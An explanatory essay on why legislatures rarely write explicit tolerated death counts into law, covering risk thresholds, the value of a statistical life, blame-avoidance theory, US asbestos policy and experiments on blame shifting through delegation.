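# Why legislatures avoid voting on how many deaths are acceptable, and what catastrophic AI risk changes

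## What would it mean for a legislature to vote on acceptable deaths?

Safety laws limit the harm from cars, medicines, factories, drinking water and other hazards, but almost none of them removes it altogether. A country could prevent many of its road deaths by setting a limit of 20 miles an hour on every road. Legislatures choose higher limits because people also want shorter journeys, and those limits trade some lives for the time saved. Stricter rules on machinery, pesticides and power stations would also prevent more deaths, but people would have to give up money or something else they value. One of the few attempts at an absolute rule is the Delaney Clause, a US ban on food additives that cause cancer, which on one reading allows no risk at all.

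A legislature votes on acceptable deaths, in the sense used here, when its members vote on a text containing a figure for the number of deaths, or the probability of death or disaster, that the law will tolerate. Members often vote on safety bills, but those bills seldom contain such a figure.

### Four degrees of explicitness

Legislatures differ in how openly they accept deaths, and the least open way is to pass a law that doesn't mention them. In 1975 the US Congress wrote fuel-economy targets for cars into law. Carmakers met them partly by building smaller and lighter cars, which protect their occupants less in a crash. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) cites a Department of Transportation estimate that the switch to smaller cars caused 1,300 deaths a year, and a separate estimate by Crandall and Graham that the standards for 1989 models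 alone would lead to 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths over a decade. Because the targets were in miles per gallon, members of Congress could vote for them without seeing any figure for deaths.

More often a legislature states the standard in words. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a US law on industrial chemicals, required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control "unreasonable" risks. This wording allows some risk and leaves the agency to decide how much. By 1990 the standard had led to only 22 actions, against five substances (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992, *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*).

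A number in a law can also trigger a duty. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act require the EPA to write further standards for a type of factory if the person most exposed to its emissions faces a lifetime cancer risk of more than one in a million, though the strictness of those standards depends on a test stated in words.

New Jersey's legislature went further and voted on how much cancer risk it would tolerate. Its 1984 drinking-water law required a state commissioner to set limits for cancer-causing chemicals that "permit cancer in no more than one in a million persons" who drink the chemical for a lifetime. The commissioner had to meet this standard only "within the limits of medical, scientific, and technological feasibility", so the real risk could be higher where no filter was good enough.

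### Risk tolerance and statistical lives

New Jersey's figure is an example of a risk tolerance, the level of risk a decision-maker will accept in return for a benefit. A numeric risk tolerance must specify both a harm and its probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) similarly defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. One of its examples, from US aviation, is that the probability of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

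*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. A "broadly acceptable" risk is one that people would dismiss as trivial in daily life. A "tolerable" risk is larger, but people put up with it for a benefit such as a job or a supply of electricity, on the understanding that someone assesses it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time. HSE treats risks above that region as unacceptable whatever the benefit, with rare exceptions. As a rough guide, it sets the top of the broadly acceptable region at a one in a million chance of death per year, and the top of the tolerable region at one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public.

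Such figures refer to statistical lives. A statistical life is one expected death spread over many people, when nobody knows in advance which of them will die. If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is one, though the actual number might be zero or three. A miner trapped underground, by contrast, is an identified life, because the rescuers know who will die if they fail.

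Viscusi uses this same group of 10,000 to explain the value of a statistical life, the money value that analysts give to preventing one expected death. Suppose each person would pay $900 to be rid of the risk. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million. The calculation is simply the payment divided by the risk:

$900 ÷ (1/10,000) = $9,000,000

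Analysts mostly estimate the payment from behaviour, above all from the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs. In figures from around 2015, Viscusi puts the average American worker's risk of dying on the job at about 1 in 25,000 a year, which at $9 million per statistical life corresponds to $360 in extra pay. The $9 million measures how people trade money against small changes in risk, not the price at which anyone would sell their own life. It is also an average, and Viscusi reports values far below it for workers in high-risk jobs and of $20 million or more for some in safer ones.

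### One in a million, worked through

The United States has about 340 million people. Suppose that each of them faces a one-in-a-million chance, every year, of dying from some product. Then:

340,000,000 × (1/1,000,000) = 340 expected deaths a year

If one in a million is instead the risk over a 70-year lifetime, the 340 deaths are spread over 70 years, which is about five a year. The same phrase can therefore describe yearly tolls that differ by a factor of 70. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both are in use. New Jersey's one in a million is for a lifetime, while HSE's is for a single year.

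The value of a statistical life converts a yearly risk of death into dollars. At $9 million per expected death, removing a yearly risk of one in a million is worth $9 a year to each person and about $3.1 billion a year to the country. An agency that decides by comparing this value with a rule's cost would adopt a rule that removed the risk for $2 billion a year and reject one that cost $5 billion. By rejecting the second rule, it would accept 340 expected deaths a year, although it had debated a dollar cost and not a number of deaths.

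Whether a one-in-a-million risk is large depends on whether it is measured for one person or for a population. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies. Societal risk is the toll on a whole population, including the chance that many people die at once. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that an American born around 1990 already had about a one-in-four chance of dying of cancer. An extra lifetime risk of one in a million raises that from 0.25 to 0.250001, and a hundred chemicals with the same risk raise it only to 0.2501, a negligible increase for one person. But if all 340 million people were exposed to all hundred chemicals, the expected toll would be 34,000 cases over a lifetime, or nearly 490 a year. If only 2,000 people were exposed to one such chemical, the expected toll would be 0.002 cases.

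The two measures differ more for disasters. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. If a plant is exactly at that limit and the accident would kill 50 of the 10,000 people living around it, the expected toll is 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01 deaths a year. The average annual risk to each resident is then one in a million, which is at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, even though the plant as a whole is at the edge of the intolerable region. HSE keeps a separate limit for such accidents because the public response to a disaster, such as a major rail crash, can show that a risk is unacceptable even when the average risk to any one person is low.

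### Two ways to write the same bill

Suppose a legislature is considering two bills on a product that exposes everyone to a one-in-a-million risk of death each year. The first would cap each person's yearly risk of death at one in a million. The second would cap expected deaths at 340 a year. For a population of 340 million, all equally exposed, the two limits are equivalent, but there is some reason to think that people would react to them differently.

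Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, asked 48 Australian students to rate the risk from eleven causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25. Each student saw the figures once as deaths per day and once, about a week later, as deaths per year. Cancer, for example, was said to kill 100 people every day or 36,500 every year. All eleven causes got higher ratings when the figures were yearly, with an average of 14.5 compared with 13.2 for daily figures. The usual explanation is that people focus on the number of deaths and adjust too little for the period or population it covers. The effect was modest, and 18 of the 48 students tended to give higher ratings to the daily figures.

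Bonner and Newell describe earlier experiments with more striking results. In one, by Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. Pinto-Prades and colleagues had people choose between medical treatments, which is closer to deciding what to tolerate. Those who saw the risk as deaths per 100 patients would choose a treatment with up to a 37.1% chance of death, while those who saw it as deaths per 1,000 would go no higher than 17.6%.

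None of these experiments compared "one in a million" with a national death toll, and none involved legislators. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports a British experiment in which people consistently rated risks as greater when they were written as "1 in x", so "one in a million" may not be the mildest way to express a probability. Still, a bare total of 340 deaths gives a large count with no denominator, and on this evidence it would probably sound worse than "one in a million". It also sounds more like a list of victims than a probability does.

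### Death counts that tolerate nothing

Some laws contain a number of deaths without setting a risk tolerance. Suppose a statute requires every chemical company to file a safety plan for any accident that could kill 50 or more people. The 50 is a severity threshold, meaning a number of deaths or dollars that defines which events a law covers without limiting how probable they may be. A company must file a plan whether its plant has a one-in-100 or a one-in-a-million yearly chance of such an accident. The statute leaves smaller accidents to other laws rather than permitting them.

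Numeric risk tolerances and severity thresholds are easy to confuse because both can include a number of deaths. HSE's limit for industrial sites also starts from 50 deaths, but it is a numeric risk tolerance because it attaches a frequency of one in 5,000 a year. Without the frequency, it would be only a severity threshold. The death counts in recent AI statutes are severity thresholds, so a legislature that passed one of these statutes has voted on a number of deaths but not on how much risk of those deaths is acceptable.

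### Who writes the numbers

Numeric risk tolerances are common in government, but agencies set most of them. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, expects operators to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

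Elected politicians are often involved when an agency sets its figure. HSE based its limit of 50 deaths on a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports on the plants, ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements, and HSE used that judgment to develop its number. On nuclear power, HSE explicitly limited itself to considering what safeguards power stations should have, and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks. California's voters also left the number to regulators in 1986, when they passed a ballot measure against discharging carcinogens into drinking water unless the discharge posed no "significant" risk. Regulators later defined significant as more than one extra cancer in 100,000 people over a lifetime.

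Rosenthal and colleagues found the same pattern across US environmental law. Congress specified by statute whether the EPA should consider health alone or also cost and feasibility, but rarely what level of cancer risk was unacceptable. Some EPA offices used fixed numbers anyway that were not in the statutes they were carrying out.

Part of the explanation may be that most of these statutes predate risk assessment as a profession, so the legislators who passed them had few reliable estimates to vote on. That reason had weakened by the 1980s, when agencies routinely calculated such risks and New Jersey's legislature had put a tolerated cancer risk into law. Legislatures still regularly pass bills that accept some deaths in return for some benefit, but they rarely vote on how many.

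## Why would a legislator rather delegate a deadly tradeoff than vote on it?

Legislators who want to stay in office have a reason not to say how many deaths are acceptable under a law. Voters may punish them for the deaths more than they reward them for the cheaper goods, shorter journeys or jobs that the law makes possible. Political scientists call it blame avoidance when politicians try harder to escape punishment for unpopular outcomes than to earn credit for popular ones. One of the main ways to avoid blame is to delegate the decision to an agency, commission, court or private body.

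### Why blame outweighs credit

Well into the 1980s, most political scientists thought that members of Congress won re-election mainly by credit claiming, or acting so that voters credit them with a benefit. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that most politicians care more about avoiding blame, because voters have a negativity bias and react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, connects this bias with psychological findings that people in general are more sensitive to losses and pay more attention to negative information than to positive information.

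Suppose a law makes 1,000 voters better off by $100 each and another 1,000 worse off by the same amount. If voters treated gains and losses alike, a legislator who supported the law would win about as many votes as he lost. But if voters have a negativity bias, those who lost money are more likely to notice the law, remember who supported it and vote against him, so he loses votes overall. This can happen even when the gains are somewhat larger than the losses.

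Weaver thought that politicians who support a policy will want credit for it if it brings constituents large benefits at little cost. Avoiding blame becomes their main concern when a policy has high costs for one group of constituents and high benefits for another. How much they focus on blame also depends on how much they want re-election and dislike risk, how many parties or candidates are competing, and how readily constituents' losses turn into lost votes. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, add that politicians respond to the threat they perceive, so a government with a large lead in the polls may pass an unpopular law without taking precautions against blame.

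A vote on deaths meets these conditions in an unusual way. The product in the earlier example benefits millions of people a little and is expected to kill 340 a year. Because these are statistical lives, the people who will die can't organise against the bill. Legislators face the blame later, when there are bereaved families and an opponent can look up who voted for the figure.

### Strategies for avoiding a vote on deaths

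Weaver described eight strategies for avoiding blame, and a legislature deciding whether to allow this product could use any of them. The most thorough is agenda limitation, keeping the question from coming up. A committee chair could decline to schedule a bill containing a risk limit. If the question comes up anyway, the bill's sponsors can redefine the issue. The fuel-economy targets of 1975, written in miles per gallon, redefined the issue this way, whether or not anyone intended it.

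Weaver calls delegation "passing the buck." The legislature tells an agency to prevent "unreasonable" risks and leaves it to decide whether 340 deaths a year are unreasonable. If the deaths cause a scandal, members can call the head of the agency to a hearing and demand to know why it allowed the product. Delegation makes this scapegoating much easier, because the agency did make the decision.

Members who can't avoid a vote may be able to share the blame for it. The leaders of both parties can agree on a limit in private and endorse it together, so that neither party can use it against the other. A member can also vote for a ban once it becomes popular, despite privately thinking that the product is worth the risk.

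Throwing good money after bad means spending more on a failing policy to spare people a loss. Here the legislature might pay for safety equipment and compensate the families without reopening the decision to allow the product. Weaver's remaining strategy is for politicians who dislike a popular measure and don't trust themselves to resist it. Suppose most members believe that preventing the last ten deaths would cost far too much, but none would dare vote against preventing them. They could avoid that vote by passing a law now that makes the agency weigh costs before it tightens any limit.

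Leaving the choice to a commission has worked for some unpopular decisions. Weaver describes how Congress closed military bases by letting a commission draw up a list that took effect unless Congress rejected it as a whole, so no member had to vote to close a particular base. But commissions have failed far more often than they have succeeded. They work best when the parties broadly agree on the policy and need what Weaver calls "a collective fig leaf" against angry voters. Where the parties disagree about the goal, as on taxes, Congress won't give a commission enough power to impose a result that some members would hate. A commission on how many deaths are tolerable would probably do better on a subject like dam safety than on one where the parties disagree about regulation.

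Another option in the 2013 paper is to govern by autopilot. Politicians write a formula into law, and when some figure reaches a trigger, the unpopular change happens without another vote. Several European countries adjust pensions for rising life expectancy this way, and the Clean Air Act's one-in-a-million trigger is similar. So a legislature may find it easier to vote for a number that requires someone else to act than for one that declares a level of death acceptable. But politicians can still override the formula, as Swedish and German governments did when they softened automatic pension cuts before elections.

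### Before and after the disaster

These strategies differ in when a politician can use them. Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which happens before anything has gone wrong, from reactive blame avoidance, which begins once the public is angry.

Politicians use anticipatory blame avoidance to make a problem less likely to attract public attention, for example by delaying a policy's burdens or making them less visible. They also use it to put themselves in a better position if the problem attracts attention anyway. For example, officials who decide whether to release dangerous prisoners early often rely on a commission of experts. The commission can't guarantee that no released prisoner will kill someone, but if one does, the official can point to its advice.

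Reactive blame avoidance relies mostly on presentation. Politicians justify what they did, deny responsibility, open an inquiry, announce a reform or demote a subordinate. Delegating does little at this stage, because a minister who hands a decision to an independent body the week after a disaster has little credibility. A legislature that wants an agency to take the blame for deaths therefore has to delegate before they happen, when the public may not yet be angry.

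People assign blame only when they perceive a harm and hold somebody responsible for it. A statute that tolerates 340 deaths a year meets both conditions, since it states the harm in advance and the roll call lists the legislators who accepted it. A law that tells an agency to prevent unreasonable risks makes the harm harder to see because its wording is vague, and makes responsibility harder to assign because it delegates the decision.

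A politician who delegates a decision, or makes it hard to see, also gives up most of the chance to claim credit if it turns out well. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect politicians to put more effort into anticipatory blame avoidance in fields where something is likely to go wrong, and suggest testing this by comparing fields with different levels of risk. The desire to avoid blame is hard to observe directly. When the strategy succeeds, there is no scandal to study, and when an agency does take the blame, the legislature may have created the agency for a different reason.

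### Delegation as disguise

The standard reasons for delegating are that modern problems are complicated and that legislators are short of time. In *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, Fiorina (1982) considered these "largely rationalizations", because politicians find the time and deal with the complexity when they have an incentive to. He asked why Congress sets up regulatory agencies when it could write laws for the courts to enforce, and he offered several possible answers without choosing between them.

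One of those answers is that an agency disguises legislators' responsibility for a law's effects. In *A Theory of Legislative Delegation*, Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson (1982) argue that if Congress writes a specific law and leaves the courts to enforce it, members who voted for it get all the approval of the people it helps and all the disapproval of the people it harms. If an agency enforces the law, voters give the agency some of the credit and some of the blame. Members will therefore prefer to delegate when the agency would take much more of the blame than of the credit, and to write a specific law when the agency would take mostly credit.

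How much credit and blame the agency takes depends on who is following the issue. An organised group such as an industry association can trace a benefit back to Congress, so members keep most of its gratitude even after delegating. Unorganised people are less likely to trace their losses back to Congress. Delegation is therefore most attractive when the winners are organised and the losers are scattered. When scattered people gain and an organised industry loses, the model implies that Congress will write precise laws and take the credit.

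People who might die from a chemical or a car are a very scattered group, since none of them can know that they belong to it. The model implies that Congress will delegate when it lets an industry expose them to a risk, which seems plausible. It also implies that Congress will write detailed protections into the statute when the industry bears the expense. The Toxic Substances Control Act doesn't fit this second prediction well, because its ban on "unreasonable" risks is vague.

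Aranson and colleagues also distinguish regulatory authority, the power to enforce the legislature's rules, from legislative authority, the power to decide what the rules should be. An agency that enforces a statutory limit of one in a million has only regulatory authority, while an agency that also chooses the limit has both. Legislators who fear blame for a number therefore need to delegate the choice of the limit as well as its enforcement.

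Once an agency exists, members of Congress can publicly attack it for being slow or harsh, then earn gratitude by helping individual constituents who have trouble with it. Agency officials don't stand for election, so they can tolerate more unpopularity than most members can.

A challenger could expose this by telling voters that the incumbent created the agency and is responsible for what it does. Aranson and colleagues think this seldom works, because people who each lose a little have little reason to listen or organise. The argument is weaker for deaths than for prices, since the families of the dead have lost a great deal and may well organise. The law professor David Schoenbrod has a moral objection to the practice, which applies whether or not voters see through it.

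### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. A law brings a member's voters a benefit of 100 and a loss of 60, in units of political support. Losses count double because of negativity bias. If the member votes for it openly, the result is:

100 − (2 × 60) = −20

The law does more good than harm, but the member loses support by voting for it. Now suppose the member votes to let an agency decide, the agency makes the same decision, and the member keeps 60% of the credit and 30% of the blame:

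(0.6 × 100) − (0.3 × 120) = 60 − 36 = +24

Delegation has turned a vote that costs the member 20 into one that earns 24, although the voters get exactly the same law. The result depends on several assumptions, and changing them one at a time gives:

| Assumption | Open vote | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −20 | +24 |
| Losses count the same as gains | +40 | +42 |
| The member keeps 60% of both credit and blame | −20 | −12 |
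| The loss is 20 instead of 60 | +60 | +48 |

Negativity bias makes an open vote a net loss for the member. Without it, the member would gain 40 by voting openly and only slightly more by delegating. With the bias, the member gains from delegating only if the agency takes a larger share of the blame than of the credit. If the member keeps 60% of both, delegating reduces the loss from 20 to 12, but blocking the law would avoid the loss entirely. With the other numbers unchanged, delegating beats an open vote if the member keeps less than two-thirds of the blame, and beats doing nothing only if the member keeps less than half.

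The example also assumes that doing nothing does the member no harm, that delegating isn't itself unpopular and that the member can predict the agency's decision. The most important assumption is the gap between 60% and 30%, which is a claim about how voters behave. Researchers have tested that claim in experiments, and some rival explanations of delegation don't depend on it.

### Delegation as a lottery

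Legislators often can't predict what an agency will do, and Aranson and colleagues argue that this uncertainty can make delegation more attractive. They build on Fiorina's idea that a vague law works like a lottery. Suppose Congress must limit a pollutant to somewhere between 0 and 20 parts per billion. It could write a limit of 10 into the statute, or let an agency choose. If every limit from 0 to 20 seems equally likely, the agency's limit will also be 10 on average. Legislators who prefer a gamble to getting its average result for certain (called "risk-acceptant") will vote to let the agency choose.

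A hypothetical calculation shows how both sides can prefer the gamble. Suppose an industry's satisfaction equals the square of the limit, and an environmental group's equals the square of the distance below 20. The industry then values a limit of 20 at 400, and the group values a limit of 0 at 400. The compromise limit of 10 is worth 100 to each. Each side's average satisfaction over all the limits the agency might choose is 400 ÷ 3, or about 133, so both would rather gamble on the agency than accept the compromise.

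The result disappears if the groups are risk-averse, as economists usually assume people are. Aranson and colleagues defend the opposite assumption by pointing out that people with intense preferences often accept risks, and that such people are prominent in early fights over regulation. Their historical example is the 1887 law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways. One representative complained that some members were voting for a phrase because it meant one thing, and others because it meant the opposite.

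Workplace safety law contains a similar phrase. Congress required the "feasible" control of toxic substances, and in a 1980 case about benzene Justice William Rehnquist called the requirement "a legislative mirage, appearing to some Members but not to others". Members who wanted strict protection and members who wanted to protect factories from high costs could both vote for the word. They would have had to disagree if the law had stated a tolerated number of deaths. Unlike the disguise theory, this explanation could hold even if voters know who is responsible.

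### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral, and breathing its dust can cause fatal lung disease and several cancers, usually 20 to 40 years later. In *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, Twight (1991) used US asbestos policy from the 1920s to 1989 to test the theory that legislators switch from claiming credit to avoiding blame when they can no longer keep the public from learning about a harm. This may be long after they learn of it themselves.

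Twight predicts that legislators respond to an industry's harm in four stages as more people learn of it. While few people know, legislators openly claim credit for helping the industry. As specialists in government find out, legislators keep helping the industry but make the help and the harm harder to see. Once the public learns of the danger, Congress begins early-stage blame avoidance by delegating to agencies and tolerating rules that are weaker than they look. In full-scale blame avoidance, the harm is severe and widely known, so legislators side with the victims, blame others for the delay and may exaggerate the danger.

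At first, legislators openly claimed credit for helping the asbestos industry. From the late 1800s to the 1920s, Congress protected manufacturers of asbestos products with tariffs of 10% to 40%. Supporters praised the mineral at hearings and passed around samples for congressmen to admire. Few policymakers seem to have noticed the early warnings. Between 1913 and 1919, six states let workers claim compensation for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and a 1918 Labor Department report said that insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

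By the mid-1930s parts of the government knew that asbestos was deadly. In 1932 the Bureau of Mines told a company that asbestos dust was among the most dangerous dusts people were exposed to. The Public Health Service published reports on asbestosis in 1935 and 1938, and in 1938 it recommended a tentative exposure limit. Some senators also had the information. At a 1936 hearing they received a list of state compensation laws, including North Carolina's, which referred to disablement or death from asbestosis. But the committee was mostly interested in silicosis, another dust disease, whose victims often died within months of starting work.

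During the Second World War, shipyards exposed about 4.5 million workers to asbestos without warning them. The officer in charge of the Navy's preventive medicine had written in 1941 that "we are not protecting the men as we should". The Navy adopted the Public Health Service's asbestos limit in 1943 but didn't enforce it. In the 1960s it tested the lungs of some shipyard workers and didn't tell them the results, even though most of the X-rays showed abnormalities consistent with asbestos disease. It first required warning signs in 1973.

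In Twight's second stage, after the war, federal support for the industry continued in less visible forms. The government sold most of its wartime stockpile to private buyers without warning labels. It then subsidised new asbestos mining and bought much of the output. Officials acknowledged that the stockpile already met all defence needs and that the purpose was to "assist the industry". The Bureau of Mines yearbook summarised new literature on asbestos, but from 1935 to 1963 it left out every article on the health hazards.

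Concealing the danger of asbestos stopped working around 1970. A scientific conference in 1964 had drawn attention to it, and many wartime shipyard workers were becoming ill. Their lawsuits attracted reporters, and a court decision in 1973 made it easier to sue manufacturers. By 1978 half of Americans knew that asbestos was harmful. Over the same years Congress gave several agencies power over such hazards, including the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the EPA.

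The agencies' rules were weaker than they appeared, as Twight's third stage predicts. OSHA lowered its limit from 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air in 1971 to 5 in 1972, 2 in 1976 and 0.2 in 1986. A worker breathes 6 to 10 million cubic centimetres of air in a shift, so the 1972 limit allowed 30 to 50 million fibres a day. OSHA also left the shortest fibres out of that limit, and until 1986 it set its limits to prevent asbestosis, not the cancers that smaller exposures can cause. The EPA banned "visible emissions" from asbestos factories, although experts knew that fibres too small to see were dangerous.

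Congress mostly left these rules alone, but it criticised the agencies when the public became alarmed. In 1977 a report for the Consumer Product Safety Commission found asbestos in about 100 consumer products, including hairdryers, and the commission initially chose not to pursue the matter. Congress acted only in 1979, after a television station tested hairdryers and broadcast the results. Congress then called the commission's chairman to hearings, where representatives publicly attacked the agency. This closely matches what Weaver means by finding a scapegoat.

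Twight dates full-scale blame avoidance from 1986, when Congress passed a law ordering the EPA to regulate asbestos in schools and emphasised that 15 million children were in buildings that contained it. The EPA had a committee of interested organisations draft the rules and committed in advance to proposing whatever the committee agreed on. Congress could blame the EPA for any problem with the rules, and the EPA could blame the committee. In 1989 the EPA also issued a ban on many asbestos products, to take full effect by 1997. Critics argued that the school rules often increased the risk, and that the ban would cost far more per life saved than other federal safety programmes.

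The timing of asbestos rules is the best evidence for Twight's theory. Officials understood the hazard by the 1940s, but the rules appeared about thirty years later, when the public found out. Twight also treats this delay as evidence against Weaver's theory. That argument is less convincing, because politicians have little blame to avoid while voters don't know that anything is wrong.

Other parts of the case are harder to interpret. Most of the people who hid the danger worked for the Navy and the Bureau of Mines, which had their own reasons to hide it. Twight acknowledges that the average member of Congress knew little about asbestos before 1970, so ignorance may explain some of the delay. The laws of the 1970s covered many kinds of hazards, so asbestos alone can't explain why Congress delegated. In the 1980s, much of the resistance to regulation came from the White House budget office,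 while Congress was pressing the EPA to act. The stages also overlap, because the government kept selling stockpiled asbestos until 1977. Twight explains this as backsliding by specialists loyal to the industry, but a theory that allows for backsliding is hard to disprove.

The case is also only one policy in one country, and Twight developed the theory and tested it on asbestos in the same article. A case that a researcher has chosen to fit a theory is weak evidence for it, because a case that didn't fit might never have been published. Twight suggested several further tests, including US policy on hazardous waste and nuclear power. Nuclear power would be an especially useful test, because the public has known about its dangers for much longer relative to the harm it has done.

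## Does delegation really shift blame, and is that why legislatures delegate?

A legislator who leaves a deadly tradeoff to an agency avoids blame only if voters blame the agency instead. Voters could still hold members of Congress responsible for the deaths because Congress knew what the agency might do. In experiments, people mostly blame whoever made the final choice, though delegation can shift much less blame in studies of public services than in laboratory games. Politicians also give up credit when they delegate, and they have reasons to delegate that are unrelated to blame.

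### A game about blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had students in Zurich play a game for real money in groups of four. One player, the decider, could split 20 points fairly, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, keeping 9 and giving 9 to a second player and 1 to each of the other two. The decider could also delegate the choice to the second player, who had the same reason to be unfair because both splits gave the two of them equal points.

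The two players who stood to lose, the receivers, could punish the others. For one point, a receiver could take away up to seven points from the rest of the group and choose who lost them. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, or about $2.40 at the time. A receiver had only one point after an unfair split, so punishing it used up everything he had won in the game. Both receivers said in advance what they would do in every situation, and a random draw determined whose decision counted. On average, they took away the following numbers of points:

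| What happened | Decider lost | Second player lost |
|---|---|---|
| The decider chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The decider delegated and the second player chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decider delegated and the second player chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| The decider chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Delegating cut the decider's punishment for an unfair split by 69%. The two players' combined punishment hardly changed (5.02 points without delegation and 5.27 with it), so delegation shifted blame to the other player.

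Many deciders seem to have expected this. When the receivers had no power to punish, 17% of deciders delegated and 66% chose the unfair split themselves. When the receivers could punish, 56% delegated and only 17% openly chose the unfair split. Delegating was also the most profitable option. Of the players who received the decision, 40% chose the unfair split, so a decider who delegated could expect:

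(0.4 × (9 − 1.31)) + (0.6 × (5 − 0.24)) = 5.93 points

Choosing either split directly earned less than 5 points on average, after punishment.

The 17% who delegated when nobody could punish them are harder to explain, because they would have earned more by choosing the unfair split themselves. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that such players want the money without thinking of themselves as greedy. A legislator might likewise prefer not to feel that he personally accepted 340 deaths, even if no voter would find out.

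In another version, students played ten rounds, each time with different partners. The receivers didn't punish delegators more as they gained experience, but the deciders delegated more often, in 53% of the first five rounds and 66% of the last five.

### How responsible is someone who delegates?

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a simple measure of responsibility. A player is responsible for an unfair split to the extent that his own move made it more likely. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is the chance that the decider chooses it, plus the chance that he delegates to someone who does:

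0.17 + (0.56 × 0.40) = 0.394

If the decider delegates, the probability becomes 0.40, so delegating has raised it by only 0.006. The second player then raises it from 0.40 to 1 by choosing the unfair split, an increase of 0.60. The decider's share of the total increase is:

0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.60) ≈ 1%

Unrounded frequencies give just under 2%. This measure predicted punishments better than measures based only on how unequal the outcome was or how unkind each player meant to be. But it underestimated the punishment of delegators, who received about a quarter of the total (1.31 of 5.27 points). Receivers may have blamed them for not guaranteeing a fair split when they could have. Compared with that option, delegating raises the probability of an unfair split from 0 to 0.40, which would make the delegator 40% responsible. Delegators' actual share of the punishment falls between 2% and 40%.

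If voters judged this way, how much blame a legislature avoided would depend on which agency it chose. If 90% of the second players had been unfair, the same calculation would make a delegating decider 69% responsible, because delegating would have made an unfair split much more likely. A legislature would therefore avoid less blame if it delegated to an agency that everyone expected to side with industry.

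People seem to be more forgiving than Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility implies. By this measure, a decider is wholly responsible if he delegates to someone who has no power to choose a fair split. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* (Hill 2015) cites an experiment by Oexl and Grossman in which receivers punished such a decider less than if he had chosen an unfair split himself. In politics, the equivalent might be a legislature that tells an agency to protect workers but gives it too small a budget to do so.

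Delegating to chance protected deciders less than delegating to a person. In one version of the Zurich game, deciders could leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. They lost 2.98 points if it did, compared with 4.64 if they chose the unfair split themselves. This 36% reduction was about half as large as the reduction from using a human delegate. Automatic formulas in law may have a similar weakness, since they give voters no official to blame.

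### From students to voters

The stakes in the Zurich game were small, with an unfair decider losing about 13 Swiss francs. The players were anonymous students, and their choices involved no deaths or elections. Receivers knew exactly who had made each choice, while voters usually depend on journalists and rival politicians to tell them. The second player also gained as much from an unfair split as the decider did, which isn't true of most agency officials. The game shows that people are willing to let a delegate take the blame, but it doesn't measure how many votes a member of Congress would save by delegating a decision about deaths.

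Hill's more basic objection to such games was that players may not think an unequal split of money is wrong. If they don't, the points they take away don't measure blame. His own participants read about legislatures that delegated decisions to agencies, then rated how blameworthy each side was. They blamed the legislature significantly less than if it had brought about the outcome directly, even when the agency had no power to change that outcome. This is close to the situation Fiorina and Aranson and colleagues had in mind, although the participants were still judging a written story.

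In an experiment described in the University of Kansas' *Study shows governments escape blame by contracting services such as prisoner transport* (2023), participants read that either a fellow inmate or a civilian had died during the transport of a prisoner. They blamed the government significantly less if a private contractor had run the transport than if the corrections department had.

The size of the effect varies widely. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, showed 1,000 people in England photographs of dangerously damaged streets and asked how much they blamed local politicians, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants who read that the politicians managed the repairs themselves gave an average rating of 80.6. The average was about 4 points lower among those who read that a unit of public managers inside the local government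 was in charge. Reading that a private contractor was in charge made no statistically significant difference.

Participants who read nothing about who managed the repairs gave a rating of 75.4, slightly lower than any other group's. The politicians in this experiment therefore gained nothing by publicising that they had delegated rather than saying nothing. Delegation helped them only in comparison with a story that put them in charge. This effect is much weaker than the one in Zurich, perhaps because people expect a council to fix its streets whoever does the work.

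*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the West, Hong Kong and South Korea. This time private contracting did reduce blame, and the effects of delegation were generally weaker in East Asia. The conflicting results on contractors make it difficult to predict which delegate will shield a politician from blame in a particular country.

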